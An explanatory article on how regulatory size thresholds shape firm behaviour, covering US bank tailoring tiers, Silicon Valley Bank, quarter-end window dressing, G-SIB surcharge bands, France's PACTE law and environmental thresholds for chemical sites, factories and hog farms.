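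A new step in the 2026 proposal might reward companies that reduce their risk early. After the preliminary review, the Council would tell a company how it could address the problem, generally within 180 days. A company in GE Capital's position could avoid entering the top tier by cutting its short-term funding at this stage. The Council could reopen the case if the company resumed its earlier practices.

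The step would work only if companies believed the Council might otherwise designate them. After more than a decade without a designation, many probably don't. It would also delay the start of the in-depth review by up to half a year. The law lets the Council move faster in an emergency, but by then it may be too late for a company to repair its finances.

### The Federal Reserve's discretion over mid-sized banks

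The Federal Reserve has a similar power over banks and can use it without a vote of the Council. When Congress relaxed the Dodd-Frank rules in 2018, it raised the size at which the stricter standards apply automatically from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. But Congress let the Federal Reserve apply them to banks with at least $100 billion if it judged this necessary to protect financial stability or the soundness of the bank. The Federal Reserve can do this by general rule or by an order aimed at a particular bank.

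The Federal Reserve has the power to judge banks individually, but in practice it has relied on a general rule that mainly sets more thresholds. In October 2019 it sorted large banks into categories, mostly by size but also by measures such as short-term funding and cross-border business. Banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets usually went into the lightest category.

This made the rules predictable, but it gave up some of the benefit of discretion. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company passed $100 billion in assets in late 2020 and entered the lightest category in 2021, which exempted it from the main rule requiring banks to hold enough ready cash for a month of withdrawals. By the end of 2022 it had about $209 billion. Most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign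 of trouble.

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. A 2018 law allowed the Federal Reserve to impose stricter standards on the bank before it reached $250 billion in assets, but the Fed hadn't done so.

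## Do grace periods and averaging stop firms from gaming a threshold?

Averaging mostly stops firms from escaping a threshold by shrinking for a day, as long as regulators average daily figures. Grace periods don't, though they give a growing firm less reason to stop just below the threshold. Rules that apply only after a firm has spent several periods above the threshold can make a brief dip below it more valuable. All three can let a fast-growing firm get much larger before the stricter rules apply to it.

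### One bank under five rules

Averaging uses a firm's mean size over a period instead of its size on one date. A multi-period rule moves a firm into a higher tier only after it has stayed above the threshold for several periods in a row. A grace period gives a firm time to comply after it crosses the threshold, without changing how its size is measured. A phase-in also gives the firm time, but introduces the obligations in stages.

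Suppose stricter rules begin at a size of 100, and a bank's size in 11 successive quarters is 92, 96, 99, 103, 107, 111, 115, 119, 123, 127 and 131. Its size stays constant during each quarter unless the bank chooses to shrink on the last day.

| How the rule works | Quarter in which duties begin | Size by then | One-day cut needed to delay them | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size on the last day of each quarter | 4 | 103 | More than 3 | One quarter |
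| Average of daily figures over four quarters | 5 | 107 | No realistic cut is enough | None |
| Average of the last four quarter-end figures | 5 | 107 | More than 5 | One quarter |
| Above 100 at four quarter-ends in a row | 7 | 115 | More than 15 | One year |
| Size on the last day of each quarter, plus a year to comply | 8 | 119 | More than 3 | One quarter |

If a bank shrinks by 8 for one day, its daily average over the year falls by only about 0.02. But if the average uses four quarter-end figures, the bank can still lower it by shrinking on one of those four days.

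The four-in-a-row rule is the easiest to exploit. If the bank dips below 100 on the last day of quarter 7, the count restarts and the duties don't begin until quarter 11. If the rules cost $1 million a quarter, the one-day dip saves the bank $4 million, compared with $1 million under a plain snapshot. The cut has to be larger, but a bank with plenty of repos or derivatives might manage it.

A grace period can remove a firm's reason to stop growing below a threshold, though it doesn't change the gain from a one-day cut. The bank in the earlier break-even example was worse off between $10 billion and $10.3 billion. At 7.7% growth a year, the average in Alvero and colleagues' sample, the bank would pass $10.3 billion in about five months. With a year's grace, it would have almost $10.8 billion in assets before it paid anything, so it would have no reason to pause. A slow-growing bank would benefit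 much less from the grace period.

### Quarter-end banks and daily-average banks

The best evidence on averaging comes from the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total exposures. Countries agreed on one international standard but measured the ratio differently. *Regulatory Incentives and Quarter-End Dynamics in the Repo Market* (Egelhof, Martin and Zinsmeister, 2017) explains that banks from the euro area, Switzerland and Japan reported the ratio as it stood on the last day of the quarter. American and British banks reported most of its components as daily averages.

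Euro area and American banks both borrow from money market funds in the US repo market. More repo borrowing increases a bank's exposures and worsens its leverage ratio. A euro area bank could therefore improve its reported ratio by cutting repos for a day, while an American bank would gain almost nothing.

Aldasoro, Ehlers and Eren used this difference in *Global Banks, Dollar Funding, and Regulation* (2018). Their 2019 slides, *Global Dollar Banking*, describe the data as about 205,000 repos between US money market funds and 39 banks from nine countries, from February 2011 to December 2017. According to Naylor and colleagues, the study found strong evidence that EU banks withdrew from the market at quarter-ends significantly more than banks elsewhere.

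The pattern also appears in prices. Japanese banks usually paid between 0.03 and 0.04 percentage points more for comparable repos than other banks did, but the gap narrowed by about 0.01 percentage points at quarter-ends. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the narrowing to Japanese banks' greater bargaining power, because the funds have fewer other borrowers when European banks withdraw. The gap didn't narrow significantly for overnight repos backed by US Treasuries, where the funds could lend to the Federal Reserve instead.

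The year-end drop in euro area banks' repos grew from about $35 billion to more than $145 billion after banks began disclosing the leverage ratio, according to text from the Bank for International Settlements reprinted by the trade site Finadium. The swings were smaller at British and American banks.

This is good evidence because all the banks faced the same customers on the same dates, and a seasonal lull at Christmas can't explain withdrawals at the end of March or June. But the study mainly uses the withdrawals to examine how funds and banks bargain over prices, so it doesn't estimate how much window dressing a country would prevent by switching to averages. Countries also differ in other ways. Japan used quarter-end figures too, yet the study attributes the withdrawals to European banks. One possible reason is that Japanese banks tended to borrow to fund longer-term assets, while the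 other banks often borrowed through repos to relend the cash, and a matched pair of short loans is easier to drop for a day.

Averaging one measure doesn't remove firms' reasons to adjust others. The Federal Reserve (2025) found that American global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) tend to lend less through repos and borrow more at quarter-ends, even though their leverage ratio uses averages. This probably lets them offset more of their lending against their borrowing, which makes their balance sheets look smaller. Their G-SIB scores still depend on year-end figures, which could explain changes in December, but not in March or June.

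The Basel Committee called window dressing "unacceptable" in 2018. The following year it asked banks to publish daily averages for repos and similar transactions alongside their quarter-end figures. Investors could then see the difference, but the change applied only to leverage ratio disclosures. The G-SIB score continued to use year-end data.

### Averages for the G-SIB score

In March 2024 the Basel Committee consulted on using averages for the score as well. The consultation was still unfinished in June 2026, according to the Financial Services Forum and Bank Policy Institute (2026), two groups that represent large banks.

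The Federal Reserve has made its own proposal for American banks. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), published on 27 March, would replace year-end values with averages for nine indicators, which together carry two-thirds of the weight in the worldwide score. The industry groups want less frequent averages for several of them:

| Indicator | Federal Reserve's proposal | Industry's request |
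|---|---|---|
| Over-the-counter derivatives | Daily | Monthly at most |
| Claims on other financial firms, and debts to them | Daily, except for some off-balance-sheet items | Monthly at most for items on the balance sheet |
| Securities held for trading or sale | Daily | No change among the main requests |
| Cross-border claims and liabilities | Monthly | Quarterly at most |
| Assets that are hard to value | Monthly | Quarterly at most |
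| Securities issued, and assets held for clients | Monthly | No change among the main requests |

Payments, underwriting and short-term wholesale funding already cover a longer period, so the method for those wouldn't change.

The Federal Reserve chose daily figures mainly where a bank can easily change its position for a reporting date. It also argues that banks already keep much of this data for other rules. For cross-border claims, a bank may have to check by hand where a guarantor or some collateral is located, so daily figures would be expensive. Hard-to-value assets are difficult to sell for just a day. The value of a bank's issued securities depends largely on its share price, which the bank can't easily lower for a reporting date and presumably wouldn't want to lower.

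The frequency affects how much a bank gains from a single dip. If it cuts an indicator by 20% for one day, the reported figure falls by:

- 20% if the rule uses one year-end value
- 5% if it averages four quarter-end values
- 1.7% if it averages 12 month-end values
- 0.08% if it averages about 250 business days

Averaging month-end figures, as the industry requested, would remove most of the gain from shrinking once a year. But a bank could shrink at the end of every month, which would be quite practical with repos, and the market might then have 12 smaller disruptions a year instead of one big one. Daily averages are worth the extra cost for repos and derivatives, especially if banks already record these positions every day.

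The groups also want the Federal Reserve to leave the data for the worldwide score unchanged until the Basel Committee decides. This objection is more serious, because that score depends on each bank's share of a worldwide total. If American banks reported averages while banks elsewhere kept reporting low December figures, the American banks' shares of that total would rise without any change in their business. But the Basel consultation has already lasted more than two years, so waiting for it could keep the year-end snapshot in place for a long time.

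American G-SIBs also calculate a second score from their own dollar amounts, and they must meet the higher of the two resulting surcharges. Averaging works better for the second score because other banks' December dips don't affect it.

The proposal is weaker for large American banks that aren't yet G-SIBs, which would average only four quarter-end values. The Federal Reserve says these banks have less to gain from managing their scores and would find daily reporting harder. That is true of most of them, but a bank scoring 128 has a strong reason to stay below the threshold of 130, and it would need to shrink on only a few days a year to do so.

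Averages can also be slow to reflect real growth. If a bank of size 100 buys another of the same size on 1 October, its average size for the year is 125, but its size at year-end is 200. The Federal Reserve asked for comments on how to handle mergers and other sudden changes.

The surcharge already has a long grace period. In an example from the Financial Services Forum and Bank Policy Institute, a surcharge based on data from the end of 2026 takes effect in January 2028 if it falls, but in January 2029 if it rises. The groups also want the Federal Reserve, if it adopts the rule in 2026, to cap surcharges at their January 2026 levels until January 2029. They argue that otherwise a bank's requirement might rise under the old formula and then fall under the new one. The cap would avoid some pointless changes, but it would also delay increases for banks whose risk really had grown.

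Comments on the American proposal closed on 18 June 2026, when the groups were asking for a final rule before the end of the year.

### Five years above the line in France

Since January 2020, France's PACTE law of 2019 has given growing firms a grace period at many staff thresholds. A firm takes on the new duties only after staying at or above the threshold for five consecutive calendar years. If its headcount falls below the threshold for one year, the count starts again.

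The law makes it less risky to hire a fiftieth employee. A firm that isn't sure it can keep 50 people busy can hire them and find out. To restart the count, the firm must average fewer than 50 employees over a whole calendar year, so laying off three people on 31 December doesn't restart it.

But the incentive to shrink becomes much stronger in the fifth year. Suppose a firm averages 52 employees for four years and 49 in the fifth. By employing three fewer people for one year, it avoids the duties for at least five more years. It could repeat this indefinitely, so the bunching might reappear among firms in their fifth year.

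The law also leaves out one of the most important duties at 50 employees. Its five-year rule covers profit-sharing, but a works council still gains its wider powers after 12 months at 50 or more. The spike at 49 should therefore shrink under the new law if firms declare 49 mainly to avoid profit-sharing, but change much less if they mainly want to avoid a works council.

A firm that first reached 50 employees in 2020 couldn't complete five years at or above that size until the end of 2024. Earlier data might show whether firms had become more willing to hire, but not whether they shrink as the five years end. The pandemic also changed headcounts in the law's first two years. Even a fall in the spike just below 50 might only mean that firms had stopped lying about their headcount, since the payroll records that Askenazy and colleagues rebuilt showed no bunching.

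### Silicon Valley Bank's three-year wait

Delays can be dangerous when a firm grows very quickly. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank describes how the bank's parent company almost tripled in size in two years:

| Date | Total assets or event |
|---|---|
| End of 2019 | $71 billion |
| End of 2020 | About $115 billion, above the $100 billion threshold |
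| First half of 2021 | Average over four quarters passes $100 billion, and the lightest category of stricter rules applies |
| End of 2021 | About $211 billion |
| March 2023 | The bank fails |
| 2024 | First supervisory stress test due |

The threshold used a four-quarter average, so the company was well above $100 billion before it entered the category. It then had a transition period before its first supervisory stress test, in which the Federal Reserve estimates a bank's losses in an imagined crisis. The Federal Reserve also tested banks in this category only every second year. Together, these delays meant that the first test was due about three years after the company had passed $100 billion.

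The rules delayed the company's stress test but exempted its category from the main liquidity requirement, so a shorter delay wouldn't have made it subject to that requirement. Under the rules before the 2018 and 2019 changes, the company would have faced both.

An earlier stress test probably would not have prevented the failure by itself. The bank lost money on bonds because interest rates rose, but in the severe scenario of the Federal Reserve's 2022 test, rates fell, so the bank might have done well. Preparing for the test could still have forced managers to improve their own models, but this is much less certain.

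The liquidity rule might have helped more. The review estimated that the company would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023 under the pre-2019 version. To comply, it would have had to hold more cash or bonds that were easy to sell, or find more stable funding. But the rule was designed for a month of withdrawals, and it might not have saved a bank whose customers tried to take out so much in a single day.

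The review blamed the bank's managers, supervisors who acted too slowly, and the weaker rules. Randal Quarles, who had led the Federal Reserve's changes in 2019, disputed that those changes contributed to the failure. His view has some support, because supervisors knew about many of the bank's problems without a stress test. They had 31 open findings against it when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. However, the review also found that the policy of lighter regulation had made supervisors more reluctant to act. The delay probably made the failure somewhat more likely, but removing it would not have been enough to save the bank.

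### How much delay is safe?

The faster a firm grows, the shorter its grace period should be. If a firm grows at a yearly rate g and has d years to comply, its size when the duties begin is:

size = threshold × (1 + g)^d

Suppose a regulator accepts that a firm may be up to 25% above the threshold by then:

| Yearly growth | Longest acceptable delay | Size after a three-year delay |
|---|---|---|
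| 3% | 7.5 years | 1.1 times the threshold |
| 7.7% | 3 years | 1.2 times the threshold |
| 25% | 1 year | 2 times the threshold |
| 72% | 5 months | 5.1 times the threshold |

The last row uses Silicon Valley Bank's average growth in 2020 and 2021. Three years might be reasonable for the average bank in Alvero and colleagues' sample, but it was far too long for Silicon Valley Bank.

A regulator could end the grace period after two years or when the firm reaches 125% of the threshold, whichever comes first. This would give a small, slow-growing firm more time to prepare than a fast-growing one. Firms might then bunch below 125%, but the regulator would already have accepted that size.

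But a firm can become more dangerous without growing. Silicon Valley Bank hardly grew in 2022, while rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds. By the end of the year, its unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity were about $15 billion, almost as much as its shareholders' equity. A limit on growth during the grace period wouldn't have caught this. Staging the duties by how quickly they can reveal a problem makes more sense. A bank can report its deposits and bond losses almost immediately, even if it needs another year to build the models for a full stress test.

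## Does replacing one cliff with many small steps reduce avoidance?

Small steps reduce how far any one firm will shrink to avoid a rule, but they can give more firms a reason to shrink a little. The only direct test is of a 2019 change to US bank rules, and it suggests that banks stopped bunching below a threshold regulators removed and started bunching below the new ones.

### Ten steps of $3 million

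Suppose the bank that earns 1% of its assets faces rules that begin at $10 billion and cost $30 million a year. It makes more profit at $10 billion than at any larger size below $13 billion. A regulator could instead apply the rules in ten equal parts, at $10 billion, $11 billion and so on up to $19 billion. Each crossing would then add $3 million a year in costs, which the bank would recover by growing $300 million past the line.

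| Number of lines | Cost of crossing each one | Range not worth choosing above each one | All the ranges together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 million | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| 3 | $10 million | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| 10 | $3 million | $300 million | $3 billion |

If banks are evenly spread by asset size, as many of them hold down their assets to stay below a threshold when there are ten thresholds as when there is one. But no bank gives up more than $300 million in assets, so the total they give up falls by 90%.

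A smooth formula would reduce avoidance even more in this example. If the bank paid 0.3% on its assets between $10 billion and $20 billion, it would still owe $30 million at $20 billion, but the charge would rise gradually from a kink at $10 billion, so the bank would never gain by stopping its growth.

The result is less encouraging if a bank's last assets earn very little, as in Alvero and colleagues' model. The loss from shrinking then grows roughly with the square of how much a bank shrinks, so a rule that costs a tenth as much still makes banks shrink about a third as much. By their formula, a rule costing 0.4% of profit keeps banks below the threshold if they would otherwise have had up to $11 billion in assets, and one costing 0.04% does so for banks that would have had up to $10.3 billion. With ten of these smaller rules at different thresholds and equally many banks near each, about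 three times as many banks would limit their size, but the total assets they gave up would be about the same. A smooth formula would also reduce total assets by roughly that amount, by making every bank slightly smaller.

Even then the steps help, because ten banks that each shrink by 1% together lose much less profit than one that shrinks by 10%. But the steps might not satisfy a regulator who mainly wants banks to stop adjusting their size.

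### The 2019 tiers for US banks

Until 2019, the Dodd-Frank rules for large banks began together at $50 billion in assets. Regulators then replaced that line with three higher ones, plus a separate tier for G-SIBs:

| Total assets | What the tier adds |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | A Federal Reserve stress test every two years and some liquidity requirements |
| $250 billion | A Federal Reserve stress test every year, the bank's own test every other year, another leverage ratio and tighter liquidity management |
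| $700 billion | The bank's own stress test every year, stricter liquidity rules, and market gains and losses on some bonds counted in capital |

Siedlarek and Wang of the Cleveland Fed used quarterly filings from 2016 to 2023 to see how banks responded to the new tiers, which took effect in 2020. For each threshold, they took the banks near that size and plotted the share of observations below each level of assets, before and after the change. A steep stretch of the curve means many banks are about the same size.

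Before 2020, banks with between $80 billion and $120 billion in assets were spread fairly evenly across that range. Afterwards the distribution rose sharply at around $90 billion, which suggests bunching below the new $100 billion threshold. There was less bunching at $250 billion. Only six banks had between $600 billion and $800 billion in assets, too few to study bunching at $700 billion.

Siedlarek and Wang have a plausible explanation for the difference. A bank that reaches $100 billion must prepare for stress tests and liquidity rules that it didn't face before, while at $250 billion it mostly does the same things more often or more strictly. The $250 billion threshold also adds a capital buffer that regulators can switch on in good times, but US regulators have never used it. If this explanation is right, banks responded less where the step was smaller, as the theory predicts.

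The thresholds didn't stop banks from growing. Four banks crossed $100 billion before the change and five after it, while two crossed $250 billion before the change and four after it.

The doubling of crossings at the old $50 billion line is weak evidence that gradation reduces avoidance, because regulators divided the rules into steps and, at the same time, reduced them for all but the largest banks. A bank growing from $49 billion to $51 billion no longer met any step, so its growth shows the effect of removing a line, not of dividing one. To show that steps reduce avoidance, a study would have to compare the combined bunching at all the new lines with the bunching at the old one, and this study doesn't.

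The cluster at $90 billion is also weaker evidence than it looks. Pandemic deposits and inflation made most banks bigger, so the cluster could come from a few banks that grew from $75 billion to $90 billion for ordinary reasons. The curve also counts the same few banks again every quarter.

One flaw, by contrast, may have made the measured change at $50 billion smaller than the real one. Congress had already relaxed the $50 billion rules in 2018, and banks seem to have responded within about a year, so some of the "before" observations come from a time when that threshold hardly mattered.

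### Narrower bands for the G-SIB surcharge

The Federal Reserve's March 2026 proposal would divide the existing surcharge steps into smaller ones. All eight American G-SIBs are currently subject to the surcharge set by their second score, which is based on their own dollar amounts. The bands for this score are 100 points wide, and each new band adds 0.5 percentage points to the surcharge. The proposal would narrow the bands to 20 points, with each adding 0.1 percentage points.

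Here is what the new bands alone would mean for a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets:

| Second score | Surcharge now | Surcharge with narrow bands | Change in required capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 430 | 2.5% | 2.3% | −$2 billion |
| 480 | 2.5% | 2.5% | None |
| 529 | 2.5% | 2.7% | +$2 billion |
| 530 | 3.0% | 2.8% | −$2 billion |

Today, going from 529 to 530 costs this bank $5 billion in extra capital. With narrow bands it would cost $1 billion. (The proposal's own example gives a score of 280 a surcharge of 2.5%, but this must be a slip, because its formula gives 1.5%.)

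The Federal Reserve made the bands wide in 2015 so that a modest change in a bank's business wouldn't usually change its surcharge. It has since noticed that the second scores tend to cluster near the top of a band, especially at year-end. Narrower bands would hurt a bank that has carefully kept its score at 529 and help one that drifted to 530.

The proposal would keep large steps in two places. A bank whose worldwide score reaches 130 would still go from no surcharge to at least 1%, a jump ten times as large as any of the new steps. The worldwide score would also keep its 100-point bands, for consistency with other countries. According to Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework Part I* (2026), that score would set the surcharge for two of the eight banks, so those two would still face the old cliffs.

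As in 2019, the regulator would loosen the rules while splitting them into smaller steps. The proposal would divide most of the weights in the second score by 1.2 and then adjust them every year for economic growth. The law firm Jones Day reports that the average surcharge would fall from 2.7% to 2.3%. Governor Michael Barr cast the only vote against the wider package of capital proposals and called its combined reduction in the largest banks' capital "unnecessary and unwise". If the banks bunch less in a few years, it will be hard to tell whether narrower bands or a lower surcharge caused the change.

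The rule wasn't final at the start of December 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected to complete it shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reported the next day that bankers and lawyers no longer expected major changes to the text.

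### A small reason to lower every score

Continuous scoring would remove the bands altogether. A straight line through the middle of the proposed bands gives this formula:

surcharge = 0.1% + 0.005% × score

For the bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, each point would then add $50 million to the capital requirement. The bank would have no threshold to stay below, but it would benefit from lowering its score by a point, whatever that score was.

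How many banks lower their scores depends on what it costs them to do so. Suppose each billion dollars of extra capital costs a bank $50 million a year, and a bank can lower its score by at most 20 points. With 100-point bands, only the fifth of banks that are less than 20 points above a line can save money, but each saves $250 million a year. With 20-point bands or a smooth formula, every bank can save, but only $50 million a year.

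| Yearly cost of taking off 20 points | Banks that do it with 100-point bands | Banks that do it with 20-point bands or a smooth formula |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | One in five | All |
| $100 million | One in five | None |
| $300 million | None | None |

Small steps therefore discourage expensive avoidance, such as turning away borrowers, but can encourage cheap avoidance, such as cancelling offsetting derivatives in December. Naylor and colleagues found that mainly the banks just below a line made extra cuts. If the Federal Reserve narrowed the bands but kept measuring banks on a single day, other banks might start making extra cuts too. This makes the proposal's switch to averages more important.

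A charge that rises with every unit also gives firms far from any threshold a reason to dispute the count, as TikTok did over the EU's supervisory fee.

### Europe's class between small and large

The European Commission added a step in May 2025 by recommending a definition of "small mid-caps". EU rules often favour small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 employees and no more than €50 million in turnover or €43 million in assets. A company that outgrows these limits can lose several benefits at once. The new class covers companies that have outgrown them but have fewer than 750 employees and no more than €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets.

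An intermediate size class softens a cliff only if the companies in it have intermediate duties. In one of the accompanying proposals, the Commission wanted to exempt organisations with fewer than 750 employees, up from 250, from keeping records of data processing unless the processing was risky. That would move the cliff for this duty from 250 to 750 employees without making it smaller. There are fewer companies around 750, but each would lose more by limiting its growth to stay below the threshold. The class is too new for anyone to know whether companies will bunch below its limits.

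### What the extra steps cost

Adding steps gives banks more thresholds to watch. The 2019 tiers replaced one dollar threshold with seven, because a bank with at least $100 billion in assets can also enter a higher tier by having $75 billion in cross-border business, short-term funding, nonbank assets or off-balance-sheet exposure. Inflation lowers the real value of each threshold. In June 2026 two bank associations asked the Federal Reserve to raise the thresholds, index them, reconsider the number of tiers and reduce cliff effects (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA, BPI urge Fed to modernize regulatory tailoring thresholds*, 2026), so the new steps evidently hadn't ended complaints about cliffs. EconoTimes reports that the Federal Reserve is working on a proposal to update its own fixed-dollar thresholds every five years, and that some of them haven't changed in four decades.

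With finer steps, a bank's requirement also changes more often. From the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, the eight G-SIBs' second scores rose by 3.4% a year. At that rate, a score of 500 would enter a new 20-point band about every 14 months and a new 100-point band about every six years. The adjustment for economic growth would slow this, but banks would still find it harder to plan their capital with the narrower bands.

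Finer steps also give banks more to argue about, as Slemrod's comparison with grading suggests. The largest American banks already disagree about how to score short-term funding. The current formula divides a bank's short-term funding by its risk-weighted assets and multiplies the result by 350. With $200 billion of such funding, a bank with $1.6 trillion in risk-weighted assets gets 44 points, while a bank with $800 billion gets 88. The proposal would drop the division and give both banks the same score. Volkova (2026) reports in *Clash of titans* that JPMorganChase and Bank of America objected to this change, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported it.

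The choice of weights can matter more than the width of the bands. In *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, the Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest banks, objects that the one-time adjustment of 20% falls far short of the economy's 91% growth since the Federal Reserve set the weights. If 480 points of a bank's score come from these weights, dividing by 1.2 leaves 400 points and dividing by 1.91 leaves 251. The difference is worth about 0.75 percentage points of surcharge, or seven of the new steps.

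The public may also learn less from small steps. Customers and journalists notice when a bank joins the G-SIB list, but few would notice a surcharge rising from 2.6% to 2.7%. Specialists would learn more, since the surcharge would follow the score more closely.

Some duties, such as having an external auditor check a company's accounts, can't be divided into small steps. A regulator could ask for a lighter review, or for an audit every second year, but the auditor would still have to learn the business and the company would still have to keep records fit for inspection. Halving the duty would therefore cut its cost by less than half. French works councils are similar, because a firm has to hold a full election to set one up, however limited the council's role.

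A regulator can avoid this by having different duties start at different firm sizes, as the 2019 tiers mostly did. But some firms are then exempt from safeguards they need, as Silicon Valley Bank was from the main liquidity rule.

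## When does avoiding a threshold lower the risk, and when does it only hide it?

Avoiding a threshold lowers the risk when a firm permanently gives up something dangerous and nobody else takes it on. A chemical plant that switches to a safer substance to escape security rules probably lowers the risk in this way. In many other cases, the danger moves elsewhere or remains but no longer appears in the official figures. Avoidance can also increase the danger, as when Japanese carmakers made cars heavier to qualify for easier fuel economy targets.

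### A test of four questions

Four questions help to tell these cases apart:

1. Does the measured quantity cause the harm, or only accompany it? Less smoke means cleaner air, but a bank that cancels two offsetting derivatives could still lose about as much as before.
2. Does the reduction last? A bank that shrinks for 31 December is soon as large as it was.
3. Does the activity end, or does it move to someone less regulated? Foreign banks moved assets from US subsidiaries into branches, which face lighter rules.
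4. Does the avoider give up something the rule was meant to secure? When a French firm falsely declares 49 employees, its staff may go without a works council.

A rough formula combines the answers:

reduction in harm = harm per unit × units cut × share of the year × share nobody else takes on − harm the rule would have prevented

Suppose each tonne of a stored chemical causes $1,000 of expected harm a year. A firm gets rid of 20 tonnes to escape a rule that would have prevented $5,000 of harm a year. If the cut is permanent and nobody else stores the chemical, harm is $15,000 a year lower than if the firm had kept its stock and complied. If a neighbour takes half of the chemical, the gain falls to $5,000. If the cut also lasts only half the year, the gain is zero. If the cut lasts a single day, harm is almost $5,000 a year higher than if the firm had complied.

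The last term in the formula applies only when avoidance is compared with compliance. If avoidance is compared with having no rule, the firm loses no safeguards, so avoidance looks better. People who disagree about whether avoidance is harmful are sometimes making different comparisons.

### Chemical sites that cut their stocks

The US Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) covered places that terrorists might attack or steal from. The Congressional Research Service's *Implementation of Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)* explains that a site with more than a set amount of a listed chemical had to register. Officials then identified the high-risk sites, which had to assess their weaknesses and submit a security plan. By June 2023 more than 45,000 sites had reported their chemicals, and the rules covered 3,242 of them, according to *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism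 Standards (CFATS) Monthly Statistics* from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme.

CISA's *CFATS Monthly Statistics* listed the typical reasons sites left the high-risk group: they removed the regulated chemical, kept less of it, switched to a weaker concentration, or were sold or closed.

The specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News (2022) discussed whether the number of covered sites was falling more because firms were avoiding regulation than because they were reducing risk. A firm could do both at once by removing chemicals. As the blog's author understands the process, a site had to report its new stock, officials reassessed the risk, and an inspector then visited to check that the chemicals were gone. The French firms that declared 49 employees received no such visit.

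A smaller stock can mean more deliveries. Suppose a plant uses 120 tonnes of a chemical a year and switches from 20-tonne deliveries to 4-tonne ones. The largest possible release at the plant falls by 80%, but the number of deliveries rises from six to 30. The expected amount spilled in crashes stays about the same, because each truck carries a fifth as much. But workers have to connect and disconnect hoses five times as often, and thieves have more trucks to target. The supplier may also have to hold the stock that the plant no longer keeps. A plant that replaces the chemical with a safer one avoids all of these problems.

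A site that left the programme presumably also cut back on guards and fences. Chemical Facility Security News considers this reasonable because a site with less to steal needs less protection.

The programme's legal authority has since lapsed, so CISA can no longer require sites to report their chemicals or let inspectors in. A plant that only kept its stock low can now refill its tanks without telling CISA, while one that redesigned its process is less likely to go back. CISA's figures don't show how many sites did each, so the claim that avoidance made the public safer is plausible but poorly documented.

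### Factories that promise to pollute less

Plants above the Clean Air Act's usual threshold of 100 tons a year are called "major sources", though the threshold is lower for hazardous pollutants and in areas with poor air quality. A plant above the threshold can avoid the stricter rules by accepting a legal limit on its emissions, and regulators then call it a "synthetic minor source". The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Should Conduct More Oversight of Synthetic-Minor-Source Permitting* (2021) gives the example of a plant that could emit 150 tons a year but accepts a restriction that keeps it to 95.

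The permit might cap production, restrict operating hours or require the plant to run pollution controls. If the plant breaks its limit, regulators can fine it and citizens can sue. The plant is therefore legally bound to stay below the threshold, whereas a bank that keeps its assets under $10 billion can change its mind at any time. Accepting a limit is also the usual choice. In 2019 the US had 27,498 plants that had done so, known as synthetic minor sources, and 12,282 major sources.

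The example doesn't prove that pollution fell by 55 tons. The threshold depends on what a plant could emit at full capacity, so a plant that would have emitted only 90 tons anyway can accept a limit of 95 without reducing its emissions. If the stricter rules would have brought the plant down to 80 tons, the public would have been better off if it had stayed a major source.

Regulators also have to be able to check the limits. The auditors reviewed 16 permits for natural gas sites in Colorado and Oklahoma, which contained 529 limits. For 102 of these, the documents had too little information to tell whether the limit was technically accurate. The auditors also found that 55 limits lacked enough monitoring to show whether the pollution controls worked as well as the permit assumed. Sixteen permits from one industry can't represent a group of more than 27,000 plants, but they show that a legally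 binding limit can still be hard to enforce.

Inspections have gaps too. The EPA expects local regulators to inspect synthetic minor sources at 80% or more of the threshold at least once every five years. A second audit, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Did Not Ensure that Two of the Largest Air Oversight Agencies* (2024), found 18 plants in Texas and 109 around Los Angeles that seemed to belong in this group. Over six years, regulators did not visit 11 of the Texas plants or 27 of the California ones. The California regulator disputed the classification, and the Texas regulator said no law required it to track such plants.

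Neither finding shows that the plants broke their limits. Avoidance probably lowers pollution here, but by less than the permits imply. Direct measurements of chimney emissions would make the reduction easier to estimate.

### Hog farms just under 2,500 animals

In 2003 the EPA tightened its rules on how large livestock farms handle manure. For farms that fatten hogs for market, the rules applied from 2,500 animals. In *Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size Just Below Regulatory Cutoff*, Sneeringer and Key (2012) compared farm sizes in the 2002 and 2007 agricultural censuses. The number of farms changed smoothly across the 2,500 threshold in 2002 but dropped sharply there by 2007. They estimate that 8% of the potentially regulated farms near the threshold, and up to 23% in some states, avoided the rules by staying just below it.

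Few of these farmers seem to have sold pigs to get under the line. *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (Sneeringer and Key, 2011) found that most of the avoidance came from new farms that opened just below it. A farmer planning a new barn can easily choose its capacity, while one who has 3,000 pigs has already paid for the space to house them.

A farm with 2,450 pigs produces less manure than one with 2,800, but a manure rule doesn't make people eat less pork, so other farms may raise the difference. If investors build two farms of 2,400 pigs instead of one of 4,800, the same amount of manure reaches the land, and none of it comes under the stricter rules. Production may also move between states. *Effects of Clean Water Act Regulations on Firm-Level Decisions in Agriculture* (Sneeringer and Key, 2010), an earlier version of the research, found that farms grew 23% less in states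 where compliance cost more.

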